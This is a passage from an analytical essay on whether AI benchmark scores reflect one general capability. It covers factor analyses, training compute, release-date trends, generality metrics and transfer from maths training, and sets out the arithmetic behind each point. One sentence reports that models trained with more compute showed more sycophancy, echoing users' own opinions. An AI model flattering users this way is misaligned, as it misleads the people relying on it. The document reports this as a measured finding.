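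The lab then estimated how well each version would predict scores left out of the fit. The measure was the sum of the log probability densities each version gave to the actual scores. The total for four axes was about 1,000 higher than for one, with a standard error of 33, and about 190 higher than for three. A gain of 1,000 spread over 2,000 scores, for example, would make a typical score about 65% more probable. Better prediction of left-out scores is much stronger evidence for extra axes than a better fit to scores already used, because adding axes always improves that fit.

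However, the data alone did not determine the axes. Only 6% of the table's cells contain a score, which is about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. The lab therefore required that experts be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and that a committee be at least as good as its members, but the runs still produced two sets. All the runs agreed only after the lab also assumed that new releases in a model line tend to improve on earlier ones.

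Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups about 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis than the other six did, and also placed 18 older or small models differently. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. In the six majority runs, the best models are probably above the average person in fluid intelligence, but in the other four they are below.

### Sparse data and human test-takers

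Supporters of one general capability can reply that the extra axes come from gaps in the data or from including people alongside models, and either is possible. For example, suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on puzzles and 50%, 70% and 90% on science, while three people score 80%, 90% and 100% on puzzles and 20%, 30% and 40% on science. The two tests correlate perfectly within each group, but across all six the correlation is −0.50. An analyst would then need a second axis even though one ability fully describes the differences between the models.

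The legacy axis may partly reflect missing data. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024. Few recent models have scores on both these tests and newer ones, so the data provide little evidence about whether older question-answering tests measure a separate ability.

The size of the predictive gain is harder to attribute to the human scores. The lab used 52 of them. If they alone accounted for a gain of 1,000, each would have to be, on average, about 200 million times less probable under one axis than under four. Human scores could also contribute indirectly, because one that fits badly distorts the benchmark's estimated difficulty and noise, which worsens predictions for models. The comparison also favours four axes by including eight benchmarks that are easy for people and that the lab leaves out of its own one-axis index because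 they do not fit. Fitting one and four axes to the models alone would be a more direct test.

Other studies already leave people out, and their results differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used ten benchmarks, each with results for more than 100 models, and found only one factor. This supports the reply, although the paper attributes the single factor to many current benchmarks measuring the same thing.

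Burnell and colleagues found three factors in data that included only AI models, after excluding models with three or more missing scores. Kearns extracted more than one capability from a much larger sample of models, using a method that removes a dominant factor, which appears to be a proxy for model size. Multiple factors can therefore appear even when the data include no human test-takers or don't have many missing scores, but studies disagree about which abilities these factors represent.

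Cai and colleagues, who also studied only models, found that instruction following depends less on model size and the amount of training data than the models' other skills do. If that holds more widely, a larger training budget would not raise every ability equally, even though it raises most benchmark scores together.

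## How much of the general factor does training compute explain?

Larger models trained on more text usually score higher on almost every benchmark, so training compute is the obvious candidate for a shared cause. The strongest version of this hypothesis is that benchmark scores correlate only because they all rise with compute. Researchers can test this by predicting each score from compute alone, subtracting the prediction, and checking whether the remainders still correlate. Spearman removed the effect of age from children's results in a similar way.

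If the remainders are uncorrelated, compute is enough to explain the correlations between benchmark scores. If they still correlate, models with equal compute must differ in something else that affects many benchmarks. That could be a single ability or another shared cause, such as better training data, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

Suppose compute explains a share s of the variance in each of two scores, and the remainders correlate at r′. The original correlation is then

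r = s + (1 − s) r′

The first term is the correlation that compute creates. The second is the correlation between the parts of the scores that compute doesn't explain, multiplied by 1 − s because those parts make up only that share of the variance. For a correlation of 0.7 to vanish after controlling for compute, compute would have to explain 70% of the variance in each score.

### Removing model size from 19 sets of puzzles

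Kearns ran this test on his 4,395 models and 19 sets of BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, using parameter count instead of compute. For each set, he fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its size. The variance in scores explained by size ranged from 12% on the puzzles about who is lying to 52% on those about humorous changes to names.

After he subtracted these predictions, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance. Parallel analysis kept six factors instead of five, though the sixth barely met the threshold.

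These figures fit the formula if size explains about 30% of the variance in each score, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.48 ≈ 0.64. Size then accounts for 0.30 of the original 0.64 correlation, a little under half. The fall to 0.48 makes its contribution look smaller because 0.48 is roughly the remaining 0.34 divided by the 0.7 of the variance that size doesn't explain.

Model size is an important shared cause but not the only one, because the puzzle sets still correlate about as strongly as mental tests do in people after the effect of size is removed.

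### Does size remove the dominant factor?

Kearns also makes the stronger claim that the dominant factor in an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores is a proxy for model size, as is the general factor Ilić and Gignac found. He bases this on his "structured capabilities" model, a latent factor model in which parameter count influences the abilities and the scores are transformed to straighten the S-shaped curves. The largest factor accounts for 41% of the explained variance in this model, compared with 72% in the ordinary analysis.

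However, his model differs from the ordinary one in two ways, and he also fitted a version with the transformed scores but no size term.

| Scores | Size term | Shares of the largest factors | Variance in each factor that size explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

The shares in the last two rows are almost identical, so the transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, with the size term contributing little. The size term makes the abilities depend on size rather than removing its effect, and all three large factors in the last row still vary with size.

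The split also doesn't show that the general dimension has disappeared, because Kearns let the factors correlate, so two large factors can have much in common. The eigenvalue of 9.34 is more informative because it comes from scores with the effect of size removed. It still represents about half the variance.

The three factors may also partly reflect how difficult the tasks are. The first starts to rise in small models and affects tasks such as counting objects. The second rises in larger models and affects sarcasm and causal judgement. The third appears mostly in the largest models and affects puzzles that require keeping track of several steps. Separate abilities could produce this sequence, but so could a single ability if some tasks require more of it than others and the transformation doesn't fully correct for this.

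The measures of fit are inconclusive. Adding size made the transformed model fit slightly worse on a conventional index (0.978, down from 0.984) but better on two criteria that balance likelihood against the number of parameters. That improvement mainly shows that an AI model's size helps predict its scores, which supporters of a general ability also accept.

Model size leaves much of the largest factor unexplained in other studies too. Kearns reports that size accounts for 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. In the 29 early models that Burnell and colleagues analysed, the comprehension factor correlated with the logarithm of size at 0.70, which corresponds to 49% of the variance. Kearns's own figure is 47%. Since size explains only a quarter to a half of the variance in these three different samples, the largest factor is unlikely to be merely a proxy for size.

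### Predicting puzzles left out of the fit

Kearns then compared how well the abilities he had identified and principal components predict scores on new tasks. He left out one puzzle set at a time and estimated five abilities or components from the other 18. He fitted their relationship to scores on the left-out set using the models in the bottom 80% on that set, then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

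The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for his abilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. His abilities did better than the components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test treats the two lists of errors as unrelated. A paired test, which compares them set by set, suits the design better but still gives a p-value of about 0.18.

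One set, on working out when someone was free during a day, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two averages. Without it, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns also calculated the components from raw scores but the abilities in his model from transformed ones, so the transformation may again explain part of its advantage.

Predicting a model's score on the missing puzzle set from its size alone gave much larger errors than either method based on its scores on the other 18 sets. This is the more important result for the common-cause hypothesis. If size were the only common influence on the scores, the other 18 could help only by indicating how large the model was, and knowing its actual size should work at least as well. Models of similar size must therefore differ in other ways that carry over from one puzzle set to another.

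### Why parameter count is a poor stand-in for compute

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes ten times as much compute to train on 10 trillion tokens as on 1 trillion. Removing the effect of parameter count does not remove this difference, so some of the effect of compute remains in the scores.

This could explain all of Kearns's remaining correlation. Suppose compute is the only shared cause and explains 64% of the variance in each score, so every pair of sets correlates at 0.64. Suppose also that the logarithm of size explains 48% of the variance in the logarithm of compute. Size then explains 0.64 × 0.48, or 31%, of the variance in each score, and the unexplained parts of the scores correlate at (0.64 − 0.31)/0.69, or 0.48. These figures are almost exactly the same as his.

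His result therefore can't rule out compute as the only cause. But compute, measured directly, is less likely to explain anything close to 64% of the differences between scores because many of the leaderboard's entries are tuned or merged versions of the same few base models. These versions have nearly the same training compute, so differences between them must come mostly from later training.

### Measuring compute directly

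*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that training compute has a very strong effect on general capability. The paper examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything else. Its "capabilities score" was the first principal component of models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and competition mathematics. This component accounted for 78.3% of the variance in scores among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models. Where developers had not published their training compute, Ren and colleagues estimated it from the number of parameters and training tokens.

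Among the base models, the capabilities score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with compute. The first component explains 78.3% of the variance in 12 benchmarks, which implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between them. If the actual scores correlate with compute as strongly as their ranks do, and compute affects all 12 benchmarks equally, compute explains about 73% of the variance in each. Removing its effect would reduce the average correlation between benchmarks to only 0.13. This estimate is fragile because the sample is so small that a true correlation of 0.92 with compute is also plausible, and that would raise the remaining correlation to 0.30. Even so, compute seems to explain much more in these base models than size does in Kearns's larger and more mixed sample.

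Compute also correlates with scores on tests designed for other purposes. Among the chat models, Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 for a test of everyday ethics and 0.83 for TruthfulQA, although TruthfulQA scores had fallen with size in the Pythia family. But models trained with more compute did worse on a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's own opinions (−0.67). Resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safety training had only weak negative correlations with compute.

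The relation is looser in a larger and more recent sample. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used compute itself to explain the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For model i from developer j, released in period t, they fitted

log(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β₀ + β log(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

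where y is the score and c the training compute. The period effect δ captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect ν captures lasting differences between companies. Whatever is specific to one model goes into ε. Holding period and developer constant, ten times as much compute raised the log odds by 0.79. A model that would have scored 50% would therefore score about 69%.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among those from major developers. If the first figure applied to every benchmark, compute would contribute 0.32 to each correlation. Given Kearns's average correlation of 0.64, the parts of the scores that compute doesn't explain would then correlate at 0.47, almost the same as he found after removing size. The method divides any overlap between compute, period and developer among the three, so compute on its own might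 explain more than 32%. Still, 32% is far below the 64% needed for compute to be the only cause of the average correlation.

Another result from Mertens and colleagues makes compute seem far more important. They split the predicted score of the best model in a period into its components, and attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. In their data, the compute used to train the best model grew almost 5,000-fold. This is strong evidence that compute drove progress over those years, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference between competing frontier models comes from compute.

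### Data, algorithms and post-training

Other factors besides training compute can improve many scores at once. Better training data or a more efficient network design can help a model learn more facts and better ways of solving problems with the same number of operations. Post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, can improve how it follows instructions and works through problems. If developers differ in any of these, benchmark scores will still correlate with each other after controlling for compute, even if models have no single underlying ability.

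Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared by all developers was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute over the period they studied. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Microsoft's figure may be partly due to training on text generated by other models, as with Phi-1.5. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th.

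Compute, shared progress and the developer together explained 53% to 68% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, depending on the sample. If these three causes affected every benchmark equally and nothing else were shared, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.53 to 0.68. That is close to the average correlations of 0.64 in Kearns's data and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's. A few shared causes could therefore produce most of the positive correlation typically found between benchmarks.

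However, shared progress and efficiency differences between models do not affect every benchmark equally. On competition mathematics, shared progress was equivalent to 11 times as much compute, and the efficiency gap between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have concentrated on mathematics. To the extent that they did, training efficiency depends on the skill and contributes less to a general factor. The two benchmarks were also analyzed separately, so it remains unclear whether the same models are unusually efficient on both, as a general ability beyond compute would require.

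Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives examples of the same progress. On GPQA Diamond and one other benchmark, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older models trained with the same amount of compute.

Training models to reason at length seems to be another shared cause. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. The index combines about 40 benchmarks, so this training must have helped on many of them. But reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, and comparing the two trends does not separate the effect of that compute from the effect of training.

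### Samples that span several years

Almost all these causes change over time. Newer models tend to have more compute, better data and more effective post-training, so a sample that covers several years combines the effects of all three. Epoch AI notes that this raises the correlations between benchmarks, especially those that cover few models. In a shorter account of the same analysis, Epoch AI suggests that this partly explains the high correlation between METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, two benchmarks on which current models differ.

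Scores on two unrelated skills can correlate because both rise over time. Suppose the average score on each skill rises by 10 percentage points a year, and models released at the same time vary randomly around that average, independently on each skill, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models released at the same time, the two scores do not correlate. If release dates are spread evenly over one year, the trend adds a variance of 100/12, or 8.3, to the chance variance of 25, and the correlation is 8.3/33.3, or 0.25. Over three years, the variance from the trend is nine times as large, and the correlation rises to 0.75. Over six years, it reaches 0.92.

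*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports an average correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks. Its set of models includes both GPT-4 and o1-preview, which were released 18 months apart. The paper also examines the effect of release date.

The most direct test on recent models, in *One Capability or Many?*, controls for release date instead of training compute. It uses results as of 6 July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. The main sample has 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79. Release date explains about half the variation in the largest factor.

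Subtracting the date trend from every score lowered the general factor's share of the variance explained by three factors together from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small increase to a large drop. When the analysis included only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

These shares divide the explained variance among three factors, although parallel analysis supported only one, both before and after the adjustment. The parallel analysis result is more informative about the general factor, because it shows that models still differ along one main dimension after the date trend is removed.

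For the 58 models with known compute, removing release date alone lowered the largest factor's share by 16.5 points, while removing both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The paper suggests that the two variables overlap because newer models are also larger. Overlap would explain why removing compute adds little to the drop, but not why the drop gets smaller. Removing a second variable can only take more variance out of the scores, so the largest factor's share must have recovered either because the other two factors lost proportionally more or because 58 models are too few for a stable division into three factors. The result is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that compute matters little once release date is accounted for.

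### Missing compute figures for frontier models

Settling how much of the general factor training compute explains would require compute figures for the leading models, which developers of closed models generally do not publish. Epoch AI had no compute estimate for some top performers, including o1, and noted in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, particularly recent ones. The gap has widened with the models of 2026. *One Capability or Many?* uses release date partly because most of the models it covers have no published parameter count either.

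Release date is a poor substitute for training compute. It doesn't show whether a model improved because its developer used ten times as much compute or better data, and it is the same for a large and a small model released on the same day. Training compute is better documented for open models, but many of them are small or derived from one another. Among open models, benchmark scores remain substantially correlated after accounting for compute and size, but in the few base models that Ren and colleagues studied, compute left little unexplained.

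Even complete training compute figures would need careful definition, because the usual formula leaves out the compute that reasoning models use for later training and for each answer. Two models with the same figure could differ on every benchmark because one used more of this extra compute, and an analysis that left it out would count that difference as part of a general ability.

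## Does a general factor across models show generality within one model?

Compute, data and post-training help explain why one model outscores another on many benchmarks at once. But we can't infer from them, or from the general factor, whether any single model is about equally good at different kinds of task, which is what people usually mean when they call a system general. The general factor reflects only differences between models, so it doesn't capture a weakness that every model shares, such as the inability to store long-term memories.

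### How a shared profile disappears

Shared weaknesses drop out when analysts subtract each test's average before correlating the scores. Suppose three models take four tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Programming | Planning | Tracking objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 55% | 25% | 5% |
| B | 85% | 65% | 35% | 15% |
| C | 95% | 75% | 45% | 25% |
| Average | 85% | 65% | 35% | 15% |

Each model's best and worst scores are 70 points apart. But once the analyst subtracts each test's average, A is 10 points below average on every test, B is average and C is 10 points above. The four columns are identical, so every pair of tests correlates at 1 and the first principal component accounts for 100% of the variance.

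Three models that scored 40%, 50% and 60% respectively on all four tests would produce the same deviations, and therefore the same component. Factor analysis cannot distinguish the two groups.

The lack of a general factor across models also doesn't show that any one model performs unevenly across tests. Suppose three models score (50%, 51%, 49%), (51%, 49%, 50%) and (49%, 50%, 51%) on three tests. Each model's scores are within 2 points of each other, but every pair of tests correlates at −0.5, so there is no general factor.

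### The same gap in psychology

Psychologists have the same problem with people. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) discusses the claim that Einstein would not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. A factor analysis of test scores can support a claim about differences between people, such as that Einstein outscored someone else because he was more intelligent. It can't show that intelligence produced Einstein's own answers, because a cause has to vary together with its effect, and his intelligence is a constant in the analysis.

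They also imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is a concept for describing how people differ, not one of these steps. Two people with the same level of it may solve a problem, or fail to, in different ways.

With height, by contrast, a change in one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Borsboom and colleagues think psychologists have yet to show that intelligence works this way. They cite simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and others in which one simulated person's scores had one factor, another's had two, and so on. A statistical model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences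 between people extremely well.

In 2004 Molenaar set out a condition, ergodicity, for patterns across people to match patterns within one person. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) explain in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that the same statistical model has to apply to everyone, and nobody's results may drift over time. People rarely meet this condition. For example, someone who tries to type faster makes more errors, but across people, faster typists make fewer errors because good typists are both quick and accurate.

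Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues studied this question for human mental abilities in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020). They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tests of speed and memory on about 100 days over six months, then analysed how each person's scores rose and fell together from day to day. The patterns varied from person to person, and the general factor was much weaker within people than between them. The factor between people can still be real, because genes and schooling differ between people but change little in six months, while day-to-day changes in scores depend more on things like motivation.

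Practice also changed what some of the tests measured. The working-memory tests correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 with a separate reasoning test before the daily sessions, but only at 0.50 to 0.68 afterwards. Training models for a benchmark may similarly make a higher score weaker evidence of related skills.

Not everyone accepts that the two levels are separate. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals. If he is right, the general factor in benchmark scores could be a cause only if changing it in one model changed that model's scores. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger had clearly spelled out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models.

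Differences between individuals can still tell us about what happens within them. As Borsboom and Haslbeck point out, scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people. Likewise, any theory of how language models work has to explain why their benchmark scores correlate, though several theories can explain this.

A released model's weights are fixed, and so is its place on the general factor. Researchers can still examine how its successes are spread over easy and hard tasks. They can also train a copy further on one skill and test it again, which psychologists cannot do with a person.

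### A measure of generality for a single system

A model's percentages on different tests depend on how hard the tests are, so comparing them is not enough to measure its generality. If a test designer replaced hard planning problems with easy ones, a model that was weak at planning would have similar scores across the tests. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore include difficulty in their definition. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it.

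Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves. They then define

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. The integral in the second line weights each success by its difficulty, so for a given capability the integral is larger when a system solves hard problems but misses easy ones. If the system solves everything up to its capability and nothing beyond, the two terms under the root cancel, so spread is zero and generality is infinite.

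Two hypothetical systems attempt problems with difficulties from 0 to 10. System P solves every problem below 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6. System Q solves half the problems at every difficulty.

| System | Capability Ψ | ∫ h ψ(h) dh | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 13 | √(26 − 25) = 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 25 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |

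The two systems are equally capable, but P is five times as general. Q might be a specialist that solves every problem about numbers and none about words, which would lower its measured generality even if nobody had sorted the problems by subject. But Q might also be an unreliable system that gets any problem right half the time. Both cases produce the same curve, so a low value needs further examination to tell which one it reflects.

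Unlike a general factor, this measure can be calculated from just one system. If an analyst adds many copies of an odd specialist to a sample, the general factor can change so much that the ordinary systems look odd. The copies don't change the generality of P or Q, as long as difficulty is based on the problems themselves.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on 48 people and 12 computer programs continuing or completing letter series. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that type but missed easy ones of other types. In a separate maze test with 496 people, no factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. In the first table, by contrast, the general factor is perfect but no model performs evenly across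 tasks.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst defines difficulty. If difficulty is how often models fail, tracking objects is the hardest of the four tests in the first table and knowledge is the easiest. All three models then succeed less as difficulty rises, and the unevenness they share disappears again. If difficulty is instead how often people fail, and people find the tests hard in the opposite order, the same models do better on harder tests and look highly specialised.

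Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from properties of the problem, such as its size or the memory it requires. This works well for mazes, but it is less clear how to put a legal question and a visual puzzle on the same scale. The researchers leave a universal measure of difficulty to future work.

### Six systems with similar profiles

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, found something close to the shared profile of the invented example. They tested three of Google's Gemini models and three of OpenAI's smaller models on 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks. Using the ADeLe method, they had two language models rate how much each item demands of each ability in a new set of 18. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight, because items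 that demand a lot of one ability tend to demand a lot of others.

A Bayesian model then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate its level on each ability. One unit of ability corresponds to one step on the demand scale.

| Ability | Average level of the six systems | Average uncertainty (standard deviation) | Accuracy on items that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 0.37 | 59.0% |
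| Social understanding | 4.08 | 0.42 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 0.38 | 58.8% |
| Integrating information and control | 3.70 | 0.38 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 0.39 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 0.19 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 0.15 | 56.8% |
| Keeping track of objects | 0.29 | 0.15 | 45.8% |

The averages for the eight abilities span 5.3 units, while the systems' overall levels span only about 1.1, from roughly 2.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.70. Factual knowledge was the strongest ability in five of the six systems.

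Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which abilities matter for 18 kinds of work activity, such as research or building rapport, and used the answers to weight the models' profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. The order was stable partly because most activities had similar weights. A model can be the best of the six for every activity and still be far better at some things than at others.

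However, the profiles are not identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, against 2.37 for the next-best system and an average of about 1.3 for the other four. Planning is a clear weakness in most of the systems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, scored above its own overall level there. The two Gemini 3 models also stood out in integrating information and in control, while knowledge and language differed little across the six. If the systems differed only in overall level, the gaps between them would be the same in all eight abilities.

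It is harder to say how uneven the systems really are, because Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 is equally demanding for every ability. If the scale for factual knowledge is too generous, it raises all six systems' scores for that ability by the same amount, which alone would create a shared peak.

The raw results also vary much less across abilities than the profiles do. Accuracy was 59.0% on items that need factual knowledge and 56.8% on items that need instrumental reasoning. Each ability is needed for more than 90% of the items, so the gap of over four levels between the two comes largely from how the Bayesian model divides credit between them. The standard deviations in the table assume that this model is correct. In a check on 20 simulated systems, the method recovered the shapes of their profiles with a correlation of 0.92, but the simulations used the same assumptions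 as the analysis. The study is therefore better evidence that these systems share weaknesses than of how large those weaknesses are.

### Training one skill and testing the others

Training a model on one skill and testing it on others shows more directly how its abilities are connected. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, training in mathematics should also improve programming and reading, while in the "contingent" world it should improve only mathematics.

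*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not improved at other tasks. Gains carried over to other tasks more reliably in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, than in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions.

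These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning. Others imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. Of these, the table shows the copy that imitated long reasoning. "Other reasoning" covers graduate-level science, programming, planning and medical questions. The last row covers conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and recognising false statements. All scores are averages.

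| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning (4 tests) | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Other reasoning without planning | 36.6% | 46.2% | 37.5% |
| Non-reasoning (4 tests) | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0% as the second average for reinforcement learning, but their four scores average 51.0%.)

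Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6% and the science score from 42.6% to 57.7%. Imitation produced nearly as large a gain in mathematics, but the programming score fell to 21.9% and the non-reasoning average dropped by more than half. The effect of a mathematics gain on other skills therefore depends on the training method.

The planning test makes the transfer look larger than it probably is. Under reinforcement learning, the planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain in other reasoning. But the planning score rose just as much in the copies that learned by imitation, even though they got worse at programming. The base model had not been trained to answer questions, so it may have lost most of its marks for the form of its answers. Without the planning test, other reasoning gained 9.5 points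 under reinforcement learning, a little over a third of the 26-point gain in mathematics.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each one changes the model. Reinforcement learning changed the model's next-word predictions less than imitation did. In mathematics, it mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also affected many irrelevant words. This fits the idea that the model acquired a habit of checking and redirecting its reasoning that is useful in other subjects too. The evidence from inside the network is weaker. On non-reasoning tasks, the model's internal representations shifted by 36.9 units under reinforcement learning and 38.2 under imitation of long reasoning, a difference hardly large enough to explain the gap between average scores of 53.2% and 21.1%.

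*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on other mathematics benchmarks, but the gains did not readily carry over to programming, science or logic. The largest models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on.

The two experiments conflict on programming and science, but they can't be compared on logic puzzles because none of the 12 tests used by Huan and colleagues covered them. Different training data or starting models could explain the conflict, particularly if some of the gains Huan and colleagues reported came from a base model learning how to answer at all. A control group rewarded only for the form of its answers would help separate that effect from gains in ability.

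Neither experiment supports the simplest version of the single-ability view, in which a model that gets better at mathematics gets better at everything. A defender of that view could reply that imitation only damaged how the model expresses its answers. This is plausible for conversation and recognising false statements, where scores fell to about 2%. It is a less natural explanation for the decline on the logic puzzle, which occurred during reinforcement learning.

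The simplest contingent world doesn't fit either if the gains in science and programming are real. A transfer of about a third is between the earlier predictions of none for separate budgets and half for mutualism, though percentage points on different benchmarks are too different to compare exactly.

Huan and colleagues' results best fit a reasoning skill that mathematics, science and programming partly share but that matters much less elsewhere. Reinforcement learning raised the score for following instructions only from 69.2% to 70.0%. Developers who also want to improve instruction following would probably have to train for it separately. If most developers train for both, reasoning and instruction following will still rise together across models.

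## What a model's departures from the general factor reveal

Training on one skill can raise a model's general level, but it can also make its skills more uneven. This unevenness appears in the residuals, the differences between the model's actual scores and those its general level predicts. A large residual may show what the developer concentrated on, but it may also come from test questions in the training data, practice on the test's format, or imitation of another model.

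### A residual on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts a score for every model on every benchmark, which makes residuals easy to calculate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, such as GPT-5, the predicted score is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × (150 − 145.4))) = 59%

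If the model actually scores 69%, its residual is +10 percentage points.

The abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI have the same difficulty as WeirdML but a slope of 0.21, so the same model should score 72%. A score of 82% would also be 10 percentage points too high, but it would be a smaller departure in capability. The curve predicts 69% on WeirdML at an ECI of 155.4, and 82% on ARC-AGI at an ECI of 152.6. The 10 extra percentage points therefore correspond to 5.4 ECI points on WeirdML and only 2.6 on ARC-AGI.

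Epoch AI also estimates how far scores normally stray from the curve. If μ is the predicted score, the standard deviation is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's standard deviation at a predicted score of 50%. Before fitting the data, Epoch AI assumes that σ_b is around 0.1 for a typical benchmark. With that value, the standard deviation is 9.8 points at a predicted score of 59%, so the surplus on WeirdML would be quite ordinary. At a predicted score of 95% it is only 4.4 points, and a 10-point shortfall would be unusual. This spread includes lasting differences in skill as well as chance, though a residual that vanishes when someone reruns the test was probably chance.

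### Why residuals correlate negatively

A change in one benchmark score also changes the residuals on the other benchmarks. Suppose an analyst uses a model's average score on five benchmarks as its general level. If the developer then raises the programming score by 25 points and leaves the other four scores unchanged, the average rises by 5 points. The programming residual therefore rises by 20, and each of the others falls by 5 even though the model performs as well on those benchmarks as before.

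This happens whenever benchmarks have nearly equal loadings on the general factor, because each model's residuals then sum to about zero. If K residuals all have variance v and their average correlation is r, the variance of their sum is

Kv + K(K − 1)rv

A sum that is always zero has no variance, so the correlation between residuals, r, must be −1/(K − 1) for K benchmarks, whatever the models are like. That is −0.25 for five benchmarks and −0.09 for 12. This value, rather than zero, is therefore the baseline for any correlation between residuals, including those in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

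Predicting each score from the other benchmarks alone doesn't solve the problem, because with equal loadings it multiplies every residual by K/(K − 1) and leaves the correlations unchanged. Estimating the general level from a separate set of m benchmarks raises the correlations instead. Any error in that estimate shifts all the residuals together, so they correlate at about +1/(m + 1) even if the skills are unrelated.

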